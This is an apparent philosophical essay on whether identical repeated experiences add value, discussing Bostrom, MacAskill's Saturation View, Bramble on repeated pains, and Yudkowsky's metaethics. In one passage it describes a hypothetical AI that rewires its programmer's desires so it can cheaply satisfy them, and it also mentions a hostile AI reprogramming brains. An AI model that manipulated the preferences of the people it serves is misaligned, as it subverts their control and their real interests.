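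The legal scholar Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, describes a case in which the person choosing isn't one of the copies. A society sends out ships full of frozen embryos, and each ship will become a permanent colony of about a million people orbiting a distant star. Splitting one set of embryos into identical twins and using the same set on every ship is easier than giving each ship a unique population, so it produces more colonies and more good lives. Livermore stipulates that the colonists don't mind being copies, and that the extra ships make up for the greater risk of all the colonies failing in the same way. He still sees some reason to prefer the unique colonies, because they would contain more varied experience.

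Even the identical colonies differ greatly from a replay future, since each holds a million different people. Livermore also claims only that variety counts for something, other things being equal, so someone could agree with him and still choose the identical colonies if there were enough extra ships.

### Do identical experiences count once?

All of these arguments about how much a replay is worth rest on the assumption that it is a second experience, which may be false. If two brains in exactly the same state share one experience, a billion identical replays contain only one experience, worth *v*. An atomist who had been adding up a billion *v*s has then miscounted. She can find the replay future nearly worthless without giving up addition or caring about variety.

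People who discount copies may think there is really only one stream of experience, or they may think that two identical streams aren't worth twice as much as one. A participant in the discussion of the online essay *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* asks which they mean.

Chappell speculates that we should measure experience by its richness rather than by the clock, which would tend to favour counting duplicates once. If a mind can represent a repetition with the mental equivalent of a ditto mark or the words "times a million", the repetition adds no richness. He gives the example of a groggy patient for whom the moments of a long operation blur together. If nothing distinguishes the fourth hour from the second for the patient, perhaps the extra hours don't count. But when a billion separate people hear the symphony, none of their brains represents the experience by referring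 to another person's. Chappell keeps this speculation separate from his diversity principle, which doesn't depend on it.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in identical states have one experience or two. He calls the one-experience view *Unification* and the two-experience view *Duplication*, and he defends Duplication. He argues that if Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no additional pain, so nobody could object to the copying on that ground.

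Unification is even harder to accept if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks quite likely. Every possible state of a human brain would then almost certainly occur somewhere already. Unification would imply that nothing we do could bring any new experience into existence, and that there would be no point in trying to make anyone happy.

He also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn from observation. Astronomers have measured the temperature of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a large enough universe, some astronomers will get a reading of 3.1 by mistake. If we count every astronomer, the correct reading is far more common, so our reading of 2.7 is good evidence. But if each possible experience exists only once, however many astronomers have it, mistaken readings are as common as correct ones.

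Finally, Bostrom finds it odd that your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, because it happened to enter a state found nowhere else, and stop at 10:34. A defender of Unification could reply that your brain never stops producing experience, but shares it with another brain for most of the evening. That reply makes the case less odd, but it doesn't solve the problem with the astronomers.

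Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. In *One Self* (1990), Zuboff imagines that you and your exact duplicate lie side by side, unconscious, while someone exchanges your bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to change places at any point, but by the end you seem to have done so. Zuboff concludes that you were in both places all along and will wake up in both. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about who is where. There are two working brains at every stage, and he sees no reason to deny that each has its own experience.

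The number of experiences may not always be whole. Bostrom thinks there can be a fraction of an extra experience when a computer's circuits are only partly duplicated or are unreliable. In *Counting Subjects* (2025), Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that in some cases there may be no definite number of conscious subjects. If so, the boundary between one experience and two may be blurred, but that gives us no reason to count two fully separate brains as one.

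Another drawback of Unification, for anyone who dislikes the replay future, is that it discounts only exact repetition. If one cup in the background is a different colour, the second experience counts in full. MacAskill makes this point in his May 2026 replies to critics of the Forethought draft. He had tried to base his own theory on Unification, but found that the ideal future would then be a vast number of lives with only trivial differences, which he thinks is monotonous too.

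### Why most theories prefer copies

Forethought's draft, which came out of MacAskill's work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, calls the world of very different people *Variety* and the world of copies *Homogeneity*. MacAskill proves that two widely accepted principles, *Pareto* and *Anonymity*, imply that Homogeneity is better. Under Pareto, one world is better than another if the same individuals exist in both and it is better for some of them and worse for none. Under Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of individuals at each level of well-being.

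Suppose Variety contains three people with very different lives, at levels 8, 9 and 10. Raising everyone to 10 while keeping their lives as different as before would be an improvement, by Pareto. The result would be exactly as good, by Anonymity, as three copies of the person who was already at 10. So the three copies are better than Variety. Most theories independently imply the same ranking, since the copies have a higher total (30 against 27), a higher average and no inequality.

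MacAskill has to give up Anonymity to rank Variety higher, because Anonymity ignores everything about a life except how good it is. He also has to give up Pareto, because the same three people might have existed either way, and if they had identical lives at 10 instead of different lives at 8, 9 and 10, two of them would be better off and nobody would be worse off. He replaces both principles with weaker ones that apply only when the kinds of lives stay the same.

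The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. In his replies to critics of the Forethought draft, MacAskill says that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not benefits to individuals. If we rule out such claims, he adds, we must also deny that art, knowledge or nature has any value beyond its benefits to people and animals. He compares Variety to a varied life, in which some moments are less good than they might have been but the life as a whole is better. The comparison is imperfect, because the person who has the lesser moments also has the rest of that life, while someone with a lesser life in Variety lives only that one.

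A 2026 forum post, *The reified referent*, develops Thornley's objection with two people in sealed rooms who never learn of each other. In one world, one of them has a foot massage while the other eats a wonderful meal. In another, both eat the meal. All these experiences are equally good, so neither person has a reason to prefer one world to the other. The author thinks that calling the first world better means imagining a spectator who watches both rooms and likes variety.

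The author admits that adding up well-being raises a similar puzzle, since no one experiences the total. The author replies that adding only counts what people feel, whereas MacAskill discounts a joy because of its relation to other joys, which nobody feels. But this reply doesn't help with equality. If two people are in separate sealed rooms, one with well-being at level 2 and the other at level 10, nobody feels the inequality, yet many people would prefer both to be at 6. Livermore draws the same comparison in defence of variety. Neither equality nor variety is part of anyone's experience, so we have to look at the whole world to see them.

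Thornley's objection also has less force when different people would exist in each world. Chappell asks who is worse off if we could create a vast number of happy people and choose not to. Those people never exist, so they can't be worse off. So someone who says that a billion happy listeners are better than one can't say whom this is better for, any more than MacAskill can. A mind that creates people of many different kinds instead of a billion copies doesn't wrong the copies, who never exist. But if it turns existing people into more varied but slightly less happy ones, those existing people do have a complaint.

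### The Saturation View

Besides long lives and lost moments, Forethought's draft uses achievements and works of art as examples. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any of its replicas, and reaching the South Pole first seems a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth time. These comparisons don't easily apply to the replay future. Bradford would say that the original *David* has a history no replica shares, and the value of hearing a symphony doesn't depend on being the first to hear it.

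The theory itself, called the *Saturation View*, starts with a map of all possible kinds of experience, or *types*. Similar types are close together. MacAskill compares the map to a colour wheel with a tiny light behind each point. A good experience sends current to the light for its own type and to those nearby, and better experiences send more. The total current at a point is its *intensity*, *x*. The brightness at that point rises with intensity, but by less and less. The draft's simplified example uses the formula

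brightness = *x* / (*x* + 1)

An intensity of 1 gives a brightness of 0.5, an intensity of 3 gives 0.75, and an intensity of 99 gives 0.99, but brightness never reaches 1. The value of a world is the total brightness of the map, minus a similar total for bad experiences.

The simplified map is a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells stand for types of experience that are clearly good or bad, and the central cell stands for experiences that are barely either. An experience in an outer cell spreads its intensity equally over its own cell and all neighbouring cells, including diagonal ones. An experience in a corner therefore covers four cells, and one in the middle of an edge covers six.

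Suppose a world contains 48 units of well-being, all from one type on an edge. Each of the six cells it lights gets an intensity of 8, so the world is worth

6 × 8/9 = 5.33

Now divide the 48 units equally among the eight outer types, 6 units each. A corner type then sends 1.5 to each cell it reaches, and an edge type sends 1. The corner cells end up with an intensity of 3.5, the edge cells with 6 and the centre with 10. This world is worth

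4 × 3.5/4.5 + 4 × 6/7 + 10/11 = 7.45

So the varied world is more valuable, although simply adding up well-being would make the two equal. It remains more valuable even if variety greatly reduces its total well-being. With only 14.4 units, 30 per cent as much as the uniform world, its value would still be 5.37. But when both worlds have 48 units, the uniform world has 72 per cent of the varied world's value. As well-being grows without limit, the values of the uniform and varied worlds approach 6 and 9 respectively. The example therefore gives little support to the view that the replay future is nearly worthless.

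MacAskill made the map unrealistically small to keep the arithmetic simple. In the full theory, each type lights only a tiny part of the map, and he thinks covering the whole map would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. He also thinks brightness should rise almost in proportion to intensity until there are a great many similar experiences. In his replies to critics of the Forethought draft, he says a second copy of a blissful person adds almost as much as the first.

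The formula above can produce this result if one experience contributes very little intensity. If it contributes 0.001, the first copy adds 0.000999 and the second 0.000997. MacAskill's draft also offers a formula that stays straight for longer:

brightness = *x* / (1 + *x*^*k*)^(1/*k*)

With *k* = 10, copies add up almost perfectly until a point is halfway to its maximum, where the error is only about one part in 10,000. He compares this to Newton's physics, which works well except in extreme conditions.

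One strange consequence of the theory is that the value of creating a life now can depend on whether people in ancient Egypt, or in another galaxy, lived in much the same way. Forethought replies in a draft that this matters only when there are huge numbers of similar lives, and that if trillions of exact copies of Egyptian society had already existed, it would seem natural to prefer creating something new. Another strange consequence is that if the universe is infinite, every type of life may already contribute as much value as it can, and on the simplest version of the theory another happy life then adds nothing. Bostrom found a similar problem for Unification. MacAskill leans towards using a number system that includes infinitely small quantities, so that the life adds an infinitely small amount, but many people will want to say that it adds more.

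MacAskill argues that the theory also solves other problems, including the *Repugnant Conclusion*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit's name for the result that an enormous number of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. On the nine-cell map, barely good experiences can light only the central cell, so they can never be worth more than 1, however many of them there are. This works because MacAskill confined them to that cell. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that the map rests on its makers' moral intuitions rather than on independent facts. The Saturation View shows that a precise and consistent theory can include a low opinion of uniformity, but it gives people who don't already share that opinion little reason to adopt it.

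### A tiny share of what was possible, or almost no value

To see what happens when each type lights only a little of the map, take 1,000 types that light only their own cells, and keep the simple formula. If a total well-being of *W* is divided equally among *N* types, the value of the world is

*N* × *W* / (*N* + *W*)

| Total well-being | All in one type | Spread over 1,000 types | Uniform world's share of the varied world's value |
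|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 500 | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 999 | 0.1% |

With a total well-being of 1,000, giving up variety removes 99.8 per cent of the value. A loss this large requires both a large total and a large map. When the total is only 1, the single type is still far from its maximum value, so the uniform world keeps half the value.

These figures partly support Yudkowsky's claim in *Value is Fragile* that a future can lose nearly everything by losing one part of human value. If the missing part is the desire for variety, the loss is almost total. But if the future contains 999 types instead of 1,000, with the same total well-being, its value falls only from 500 to 499.75, a loss of 0.05 per cent. In this model, a mind that lacked one kind of good experience, such as music or friendship, would therefore lose very little, as long as it wanted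 variety among the rest.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that it doesn't seem very hard to specify a future much better than one endless replay. In the model, having ten types instead of one raises the value from 0.999 to 9.9, which supports her point but is still only 2 per cent of 500. MacAskill stresses this gap in his replies to critics of the Forethought draft. He thinks even a future full of joyful and highly diverse lives could achieve only a small fraction of what was possible, for example if all those lives were based on human ones and none resembled the lives of aliens or AIs.

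A small fraction of what was possible can still be a great deal. A woman who wins a million pounds in a lottery with a top prize of a billion gets a thousandth of what she might have won, but she is rich. Similarly, the 0.999 in the model is a tiny share of 500, but we can't tell from the model whether it is a lot.

We can judge how good a replay future is by comparing it with something familiar, such as a single superb hour of music. Suppose there are a billion equally good types of hour, and that copies of any one hour, however many, are together worth no more than a trillion such hours each counted in full. A large enough replay future then approaches the value of a trillion superb hours, which is about the number of hours in 1.4 million lives of eighty years. This is at most a billionth of the value that was possible, but it is still enormously good.

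Suppose instead that all the copies of one hour together can never be worth more than a thousand hours. The replay future's greatest possible share is still a billionth, but its value now can't exceed that of about six weeks of superb listening. Someone could reasonably call this almost nothing for a future that fills galaxies.

The claim about shares therefore requires many types, none of which lights much of the map or holds most of its value, and a future large enough to brighten many of them. The claim that the replay future has almost no value depends on how soon copies stop adding much, not on how many other types there are. Equal Value and Unification would each support that claim, because under either one a billion exact replays are worth no more than one.

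Yudkowsky calls futures like the replay future "null", by which he seems to mean that they have almost no value. A varied and happy human civilisation that never left Earth might also achieve only a tiny share of the value the galaxies could hold, but hardly anyone would call it null. So if the replay future is much worse than that civilisation, the reason can't be that it achieves only a small share of the possible value.

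MacAskill's theory could support the stronger claim only if copies stopped adding much value very early. But he thinks that two blissful copies are much better than one, and he prefers a formula on which each copy adds nearly its full value until there are a great many. The more weight he gives to the first few thousand happy copies, the harder it is for him to call a replay future nearly worthless, however few kinds of experience it contains.

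## Whether repeated suffering also counts for less

Anyone who thinks that copies of a blissful hour soon stop adding value can call the replay future nearly worthless, but then has to decide what copies of an agonising hour add. A mind might instead fill the galaxies with the worst torment it can find, replayed in every detail. If a billion identical hours of bliss are worth hardly more than one, a billion identical hours of torment would seem to be hardly worse than one. Very few people can believe that, and most would say that a future filled with such torment is about as bad as a future can be.

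This result comes from the reasons people give for discounting repeated bliss. If a replay of the symphony adds little because it brings nothing new into the world, then a replay of the torment adds little for the same reason. Holism alone doesn't lead to this result. Moore's principle contains no formula for repetition, and he thought that two bad things could make a whole much worse than their sum.

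### A dilemma for Bramble

Timmerman and Pereira (2019) raise this objection against Bramble in *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False*. Bramble holds that purely repeated pleasures add nothing in themselves to a person's lifetime well-being. Timmerman and Pereira call this claim the Non-Repetition Requirement and argue that his view faces a problem whether or not he extends the requirement to pains.

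If he doesn't extend it, repeated pains keep all their badness while repeated pleasures lose all their goodness. Timmerman and Pereira find both this asymmetry and what it implies about how to maximise well-being deeply implausible. Suppose a man enjoys the same hour of music every day, worth 10 the first time, and feels the same twinge in his knee every morning, worth −0.1. Each day contains a hundred times as much pleasure as pain. But the music counts only once and the twinge counts every time, so his total well-being would be highest if he died after the first day. If he lives on, his total falls to 0 after a hundred days and is negative from then on.

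Suppose Bramble does extend the requirement to pains. Timmerman and Pereira argue that a life of eternal pleasure can then be just as good for a person as a life of eternal suffering. Imagine two women who have each felt every kind of pleasure and pain by the age of fifty, and who then become immortal. One spends eternity in bliss and the other in agony, but neither feels anything of a new kind, so nothing after fifty affects how well their lives go.

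They think Bramble can escape only by dropping the requirement, and he would then lose the most distinctive part of his theory. He would also lose his best answer to the case of Porky, since a large enough quantity of pigsty pleasures would again outweigh a slightly smaller quantity of the pleasures of love and learning. They conclude that hedonists should return to the standard forms of their view or give up hedonism. A standard hedonist who adds up pleasures has no difficulty with replayed torment, but has to call the replay future excellent.

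A milder discount doesn't avoid the problem. If each repeat counts half as much as the one before, the woman in bliss ends up better off than the woman in agony. But if a pain is worth −10 when it first occurs, all its repeats together add at most another −10. Repeating the same agony forever would be no worse for her than one equally bad agony of a kind she had never felt.

### Pains that have become familiar

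Bramble accepts the symmetry in *Passé Pains*, although he doesn't cite Timmerman and Pereira. He argues that a purely repeated pain is no longer bad in itself for the person who feels it. It can still do harm by ruining her concentration, crowding out pleasures or driving her to despair, so she has good reason to take a painkiller.

Bramble's evidence comes from people who feel pain without seeming to be harmed by it. In a 1928 study of asymbolia, a condition in which patients report pain but don't mind it, an investigator pricked a woman's palm. She smiled, said it hurt, and held her hand out further. Bramble himself has flown so often that turbulence no longer bothers him, though it is still uncomfortable. Other people enjoy the burn of a chilli or the shock of a freezing lake.

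Bradford, who wrote about the Stradivarius violins, explains such cases by saying that pain is bad because of how it feels, but that welcoming it can cancel the badness. Bramble thinks this reverses cause and effect. On his account, people stop minding a pain because they have noticed, perhaps without putting it into words, that it has become more of the same and no longer harms them. He adds that a person may stop minding grief or loneliness because it is too bad for her to cope with.

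Bramble thinks a pain can be harmless because of something that happened years earlier. This may seem strange, but he replies that what is bad for a person is that her life as a whole contained some pain of that kind, not any single instance of it. He answers the objection that more pain is simply worse by saying that people rarely imagine a true repeat. They imagine the pain deepening or despair setting in. He doesn't count the suffering of animals on factory farms as a true repeat, because he suspects that it gets worse over time. He also suspects that people who care little about these animals assume the animals' pains merely repeat, which he says would support his view.

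Most of Bramble's examples involve people who don't mind their pain, so they can't show whether the pain is harmless because it is familiar or because the people don't mind it. Someone who has had migraines for thirty years has felt that pain hundreds of times and still dreads the next one. Bramble could say that the dread, not the pain, harms her, or that no two migraines are quite alike.

Neither reply works for replayed torment. If the victim's memory is blank at the start of every run, despair can't build up, and each run contains exactly the terror of the first. Suppose a rescuer could prevent every run after the first. On Bramble's view, doing so would not in itself benefit the victim. This is even harder to accept than what his view implies about Schwitzgebel's goldfish. Mogensen writes in *Welfare and felt duration* that a pain is worse for you the longer it goes on, and adds, "This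 much seems obvious." He thinks it is an open question how to measure a pain's length, since a minute can feel longer or shorter than a minute, but the replayed torment feels just as long every time.

### Hens, and brains in vats

Torment can also repeat across many sufferers. Chappell considers the possibility that most factory-farmed hens have identical or nearly identical experiences. His diversity principle, that things count for less the less distinct they are, would then imply that the farms contain less badness than we would expect from the number of hens. He calls this surprising and somewhat disconcerting. The principle also seems to prove too much, because it is absurd to think that torturing a billion people might be no worse than torturing one.

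Chappell answers that our horror at the billion victims comes from ordinary cases, in which people have different memories and thoughts. Their experiences therefore differ, so his principle hardly discounts them. He thinks this may partly explain why the objection seems stronger to us when it is about people than when it is about hens, although an atomist's reasoning should apply equally to both. To test the principle, we have to imagine something much stranger, such as a farm of brains in vats, all programmed to have exactly the same experiences from beginning to end. He finds it less clear that suffering in a billion of these brains would be much worse than suffering in one.

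People may simply care less about hens than about other people, or doubt how much hens can suffer. A better test would compare a barn of identical hens with a barn of hens that each suffer differently. Anyone equally unmoved by both is not discounting the identical hens for being identical.

Some people also keep the intuition when the brains are exact copies, and Bostrom's argument about copying a brain in severe pain relies on it. It is also unclear why our reactions should become unreliable only for torment. If exact copies are too strange for us to trust our horror at a billion tortured brains, they may also be too strange for us to trust our low opinion of a billion blissful ones. Chappell could reply that our low opinion of the replay future depends on its experiences being identical, since it disappears when we make them different. Our horror at mass torture, by contrast, began with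 victims who were all different, and we may have carried it over to the vats out of habit.

### How bad hell can be on the Saturation View

MacAskill's draft for Forethought treats good and bad experiences alike by default, so each further copy of an agony adds less badness. If each agony counts only toward its own type, and agonies of one type with total strength *x* make the world worse by *x* / (*x* + 1), then one agony of strength 1 makes the world worse by 0.5. A thousand identical ones make it worse by 0.999, which is less than twice as much. Two agonies of strength 1 but of different types make it worse by 1, which is more than a billion of the same type would.

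The right-hand column of the table uses the straighter kind of formula that MacAskill prefers, with *k* = 10, and gives each agony a strength of only 0.001.

| Identical agonies | Simple formula, strength 1 each | Straighter formula, strength 0.001 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.001 |
| 1,000 | −0.999 | −0.933 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.999999 | almost exactly −1 |

In the right-hand column, a thousand agonies are 933 times as bad as one, which is close to what most people would say. But a million agonies are only about 7 per cent worse than a thousand. With the straighter formula, the problem appears only at larger numbers, but a replay future that fills galaxies would involve numbers that large.

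It also leads to what MacAskill calls the "cheap suffering" problem. The world with a thousand identical agonies scores −0.999 under the simple formula, and any finite number of further agonies of the same type would lower its score by less than 1/1,001. Adding one faint pleasure of strength 0.001, of a type the world has never contained, would raise the score by 0.001/1.001, which equals 1/1,001. Adding that pleasure together with a trillion more agonies therefore counts as an improvement.

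Forethought's draft considers letting bad experiences add up in the ordinary way, so that only good ones saturate. MacAskill has two main reasons for resisting this. One is an intuition about two hells. In Diverse Hell, an enormous number of people each suffer their own distinctive torture. In Uniform Hell, the same number of people are copies of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. He thinks Diverse Hell is worse, even though Uniform Hell contains more suffering, but he is less sure of this than of the parallel judgement about good worlds. Dante's and Buddhist descriptions of hell give his view some support, because their torments are varied. But the torments vary partly to fit the sins, and Sisyphus's punishment is terrible partly because he has to push the same boulder up the same hill forever.

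His other reason is that badness would have no limit while goodness had one. Enough barely bad lives could then outweigh any amount of bliss. A billion billion galaxies of bliss, with even a minute chance of enough such lives, would be a worse prospect than a billion galaxies of certain suffering.

He could also keep a limit on badness but make it far larger than the limit on goodness. A large and varied enough population of sufferers would then be so bad that no amount of happiness could make up for it, and he isn't sure whether to count that against the theory. Even with the higher limit, added suffering would still sometimes count for very little, though less often.

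MacAskill argues that rival views face an equally bad problem. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or already full of suffering. You can do nothing or adopt a plan that adds one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it is full. If there is any limit to how bad things can get, and you maximise expected value, you should adopt the plan when the full universe would already be close enough to that limit. So he thinks that everyone must accept that extra suffering can count for very little, let tiny chances of enormous suffering dominate every decision, or stop maximising expected value. He still calls the difficulty with very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view.

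### Giving agony its full weight

A holist who accepts the symmetry, as Bramble does, can still say that the replay future is nearly worthless if she discounts repetition steeply. But she must then also say that replaying a torment for a billion years is hardly worse than inflicting it once. Many people will be more confident that this is false than that the replay future is poor, so the symmetry gives them a reason to reject the discount.

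If variety matters only for good things, the replay future still has little value and every agony counts in full. But the replay future may then be much worse than worthless. Suppose the replayed unit is an excellent life of eighty years whose few stubbed toes and disappointments have a total value of −0.000001, and that the good in all the replays together can never be worth more than 1. The pains in a billion replays add up to −1,000, so a future made up entirely of excellent lives would be far worse than an empty universe. The replay future avoids this result only if the replayed experience contains no pain at all.

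The asymmetry also needs a justification. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions the assumption that happiness and suffering are morally symmetrical, and argues that nothing about happy states makes them a true positive counterpart to suffering. That would give us a reason to weigh suffering more heavily, but it doesn't explain why happiness should lose its value when repeated.

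Chappell doubts that good and bad lives differ fundamentally. Most people would refuse to create several happy lives if it meant also creating a miserable one. He thinks this is because most lives around us are fairly good, so a miserable one stands out. In a world where nearly everyone was wretched, he thinks, the happy lives would stand out instead, and creating them all would seem attractive. If he is right, our greater concern about bad lives itself results from holism, and we can't rely on it to conclude that repeated suffering counts in full.

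A holist could instead leave every pleasure and pain at its full value and count variety as a further good, so that suffering would always add up. *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?* (2019) proposes something similar for single lives, with novelty, compassion and aesthetic value contributing to well-being alongside pleasure. To avoid rating Diverse Hell as better because of its variety, the holist would have to count only variety among good things.

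But bliss would always add up too. If a billion replays are worth 1 each and a billion different experiences are worth 0.8 on average, a variety bonus of 300 million brings the varied future's total to 1.1 billion. The replay future is then worse, but still 91 per cent as good. That share would fall to 0.1 per cent only if the bonus were worth over 1,200 times as much as all the happiness in the varied future. Even then, the replay future would contain a billion superb experiences at full value. This approach explains why people prefer variety, but not why they think the replay future is nearly worthless.

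The remaining possibility is to distinguish what is bad for each sufferer from what is bad for the world. Each of a billion tortured copies suffers as much as a single victim would and has as strong a claim to be rescued, even if the billionth copy's suffering hardly changes the value of the world. MacAskill could use a similar distinction to answer a reader of Forethought's newsletter, who complained that on his theory a person's well-being no longer matters for that person's own sake. He could reply that it can matter fully for her sake even if it adds little to the value of the world.

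This distinction also gives us a reason to treat torment and bliss differently. Chappell points out that happy listeners who never exist have no complaint, so the only reason to create them is what they would add to the world. A tortured copy, however, has a complaint against whoever made her. So there could be a billion strong reasons not to create the tortured copies and hardly any reason to create the blissful ones beyond the first. The replay future can still be nearly worthless as a world even though every listener in it has a wonderful time.

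This view is hardest to accept when nobody is responsible and nobody can help. If a billion identical people are in agony in a galaxy that no one will ever reach, a holist of this kind has to say that the universe is hardly worse than if it contained only one of them. Her view also doesn't help with the single-subject version. If every run of the torment is fully bad for its one victim, it is hard to deny that every replay of the symphony is fully good for its one listener. His life would then be extraordinarily good for him, and she could object only to the world that contains it.

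## Human preference as the explanation

If the listener's life is extraordinarily good for him, the complaint about the replay future must be on somebody else's behalf, most obviously that of the people who complain. They want the future to hold many different things, and on the preference explanation, the only thing wrong with the replay future is that it doesn't. This explanation doesn't require finding an evil worth −9,980 in a galaxy of happy listeners, or explaining how one listener's hour loses its value because of another hour elsewhere.

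Preferences don't have to treat good and bad alike either. Someone can want a different picture on every wall and still want every leak fixed, even if the leaks are all alike. Similarly, people can want varied joys and want every agony prevented, including copies, without needing one formula for both. But appealing to preferences explains very little until we know whose preferences count and what they are about.

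### Whose preferences, and about what

Perhaps a future is good to the extent that the beings in it get what they want. The contented replayer wants the music, gets it, and wants nothing else, so his future is flawless by this test. The mind that Yudkowsky imagined has no other wish, and thinking harder would not give it one. A contented replayer's preferences therefore give us no reason to call the replay future bad.

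This test would also make the world very easy to improve. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, a 2008 blog essay, Yudkowsky describes an AI whose programmer has tried to make it do what he wants. In effect, the AI multiplies how strongly he wants something by how much of it exists. If he weakly wants something scarce and 20 units exist, the score is 20. If he strongly wants something plentiful and 30 units exist, the score is 60. So the AI alters him until he strongly wants something easy to supply, perhaps iron atoms, and then makes a lot of iron. Somebody could build a replay future the same way, by editing people until one experience was all they wanted. Yudkowsky observes that people don't judge futures this way, because if they did, they would ask to be edited.

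We could instead judge the replay future by what humans want now. If most people today want a varied future, the replay future is bad by their standard even though nobody in it complains. But some people today may dislike it only because they can't help picturing themselves bored in it, and a preference based on that mistake is a poor guide to whether that future is bad.

A more careful version counts what humans would want on reflection, after correcting their factual errors, hearing the arguments and imagining the case properly. The replay future can also be bad by this standard, but nobody has carried out the reflection, so that verdict is partly a prediction. If people's aversion to repetition is boredom felt on the listener's behalf, it might disappear on reflection, and this version would then give no reason to reject the replay future.

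The remaining version differs in what people's preferences are about. Chappell contrasts two ways of deriving a person's well-being from her preferences. The first scores each moment by the fulfilled desires she has at that moment, weighted by strength, and then adds up the scores. The second, which he illustrates with Parfit's "success theory", is based on her *global* preferences, meaning what she wants for her life as a whole.

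Counting satisfied preferences moment by moment can give a different result from looking at global preferences, even for the same contented man. Say that he wants each performance with a strength of 10 just before it begins. After a billion performances, his moment-by-moment total is 10 billion. But he may also have a standing wish, which he would report if asked, for a life that includes children and some useful work. He is then satisfied at every moment but doesn't have the life he wants. If his only global preference is for the music, none of his own preferences count against the replays. Other people's preferences still can, because people have preferences about the world as a whole, including parts they will never see.

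The preference explanation requires holistic preferences, because the argument that the judgement requires holism applies to preferences as well. Humans can rank a varied future above every replay future of the same length only if they care about what the future is like as a whole.

### A standard that people happen to carry

Yudkowsky explains value by what humans care about, though he would object to how that sounds. In *The Meaning of Right*, another of his 2008 essays, he starts with a simple machine for saving children from trains. The machine works backwards from situations in which the child lives and labels every event that leads to one. If pulling a string flips a switch that stops the train, pulling the string gets the label. The label means "leads to the child living", whatever the program calls it.

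He thinks the human label "right" works in a similar way and stands for something much larger. It covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and other things too numerous for anyone to write down. It also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind if she heard them, so her present values only approximate it.

Once the content is fixed, there are facts about what is right. Yudkowsky compares this to a brain that automatically tags any group of objects with its remainder on division by five, so that a group of 17 looks "two-ish". The objects themselves have no tags, and the person might not know how their brain gets the answer, but anyone who said the remainder was three would be wrong.

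Yudkowsky next imagines that someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. He argues that killing would still be wrong, because what he means by "right" depends on whether anyone died, not on what he currently wants. He compares "right" to "sexy". Whether something is sexy depends on the admirer, unless the word refers to one particular taste, in which case the answer is the same whoever is looking. He uses "right" in this second way, to refer to one particular standard.

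*Morality as Fixed Computation* makes the same point with two calculators. When someone enters 2 + 3, one is designed to find the sum, and the other is designed to find what it will itself display. Whatever the second calculator displays is therefore correct, even if it is 7. Yudkowsky thinks that humans who ask what is right are like the first calculator.

Novelty is part of the standard. In *No License To Be Human*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky lists some of what "right" refers to, including whatever "keeps life complex and non-repeating and aesthetic and interesting". So if a pill made everybody love replays, the replay future would be as poor as before, even though nobody would mind it.

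One commenter on *Morality as Fixed Computation* doubted that people are so attached to what they want. The commenter noted that some people study ascetic philosophies in order to want less, and asked who would turn down a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another commenter replied that such people change what they want as a means to an end, without changing their deeper aims.

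It isn't obvious which side of that line novelty falls on. A pill that made replays just as enjoyable would, like the pill that kept every holiday fresh, be a loss only to people who want variety for its own sake. A participant in *against against boredom*, an online discussion of whether to edit boredom out of people, thinks that removing it would serve our feelings at the expense of our well-being, and would rather fill the world with interesting things. His argument gives a reason to refuse the pill, but it assumes that well-being includes more than feeling good, which a hedonist would deny.

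Yudkowsky does allow values to change. He approves when people change their minds because they have learned a fact or heard a good argument, but he regards someone whose brain a hostile AI has reprogrammed as harmed. In a thousand years, most people might consider the replay future excellent. If they were persuaded by the thought that the billionth listener enjoys her hour as much as the first did, Yudkowsky can say that today's distaste may have been a mistake. Their approval would not count if it came from a drug someone put in the water.

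### Why critics call it relativism

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested summarizing Yudkowsky's position as the view that "I should do X" means that I would attempt to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary because it would make anything an informed person tried to do right by definition, just as anything the second calculator displays is correct. He thinks "I should do X" means that X answers the long question about saving people, having fun and the rest.

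Ord asked where a person's question comes from. Suppose Mary values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. No further argument would then change her mind. Is her question about her own pleasure or everyone's? Yudkowsky replied that it includes both her present concern and her openness to those arguments, and that "should", as people ordinarily use it, refers to what she would value after hearing them. This is quite close to the summary he had rejected, except that he doesn't count every influence as an argument. He admits that deciding which influences count, and in what order Mary should hear the arguments, is itself a moral judgement.

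Yudkowsky's view is still not simple subjectivism, which holds that a thing is good if whoever is judging it wants it. A simple subjectivist must call the replay future good once the judges come to like it. Yudkowsky writes in *No License To Be Human* that he is not a moral relativist. He also refuses to call his standard "h-right" (short for human-right), because the name would suggest that things are right because humans favor them.

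He illustrates this with the Pebblesorters, imaginary creatures who care only about gathering pebbles into heaps of certain sizes, which turn out to be the prime numbers. They reject a heap of 91 when someone shows them that it makes 13 rows of 7. Yudkowsky thinks they are interested in a different question from humans, so the two are not disagreeing about what is right. A human who kicks over a heap of three pebbles isn't making a mistake about prime numbers, and on this view a mind content with one experience would likewise be making no mistake about value.

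Critics tend to accept all this and still call it relativism. One commenter on *Morality as Fixed Computation* pointed out that Yudkowsky leaves no way to show that one set of concerns is more correct than another, except by the standards of one of the sets. A commenter on *No License To Be Human* agreed with nearly everything in it but said Yudkowsky was a relativist in the usual sense of the word, because most people expect a moral argument to be able to persuade any rational being. Yudkowsky says no argument could do that. According to LessWrong, where the essays now appear, he worried that they had failed to convey his central point.

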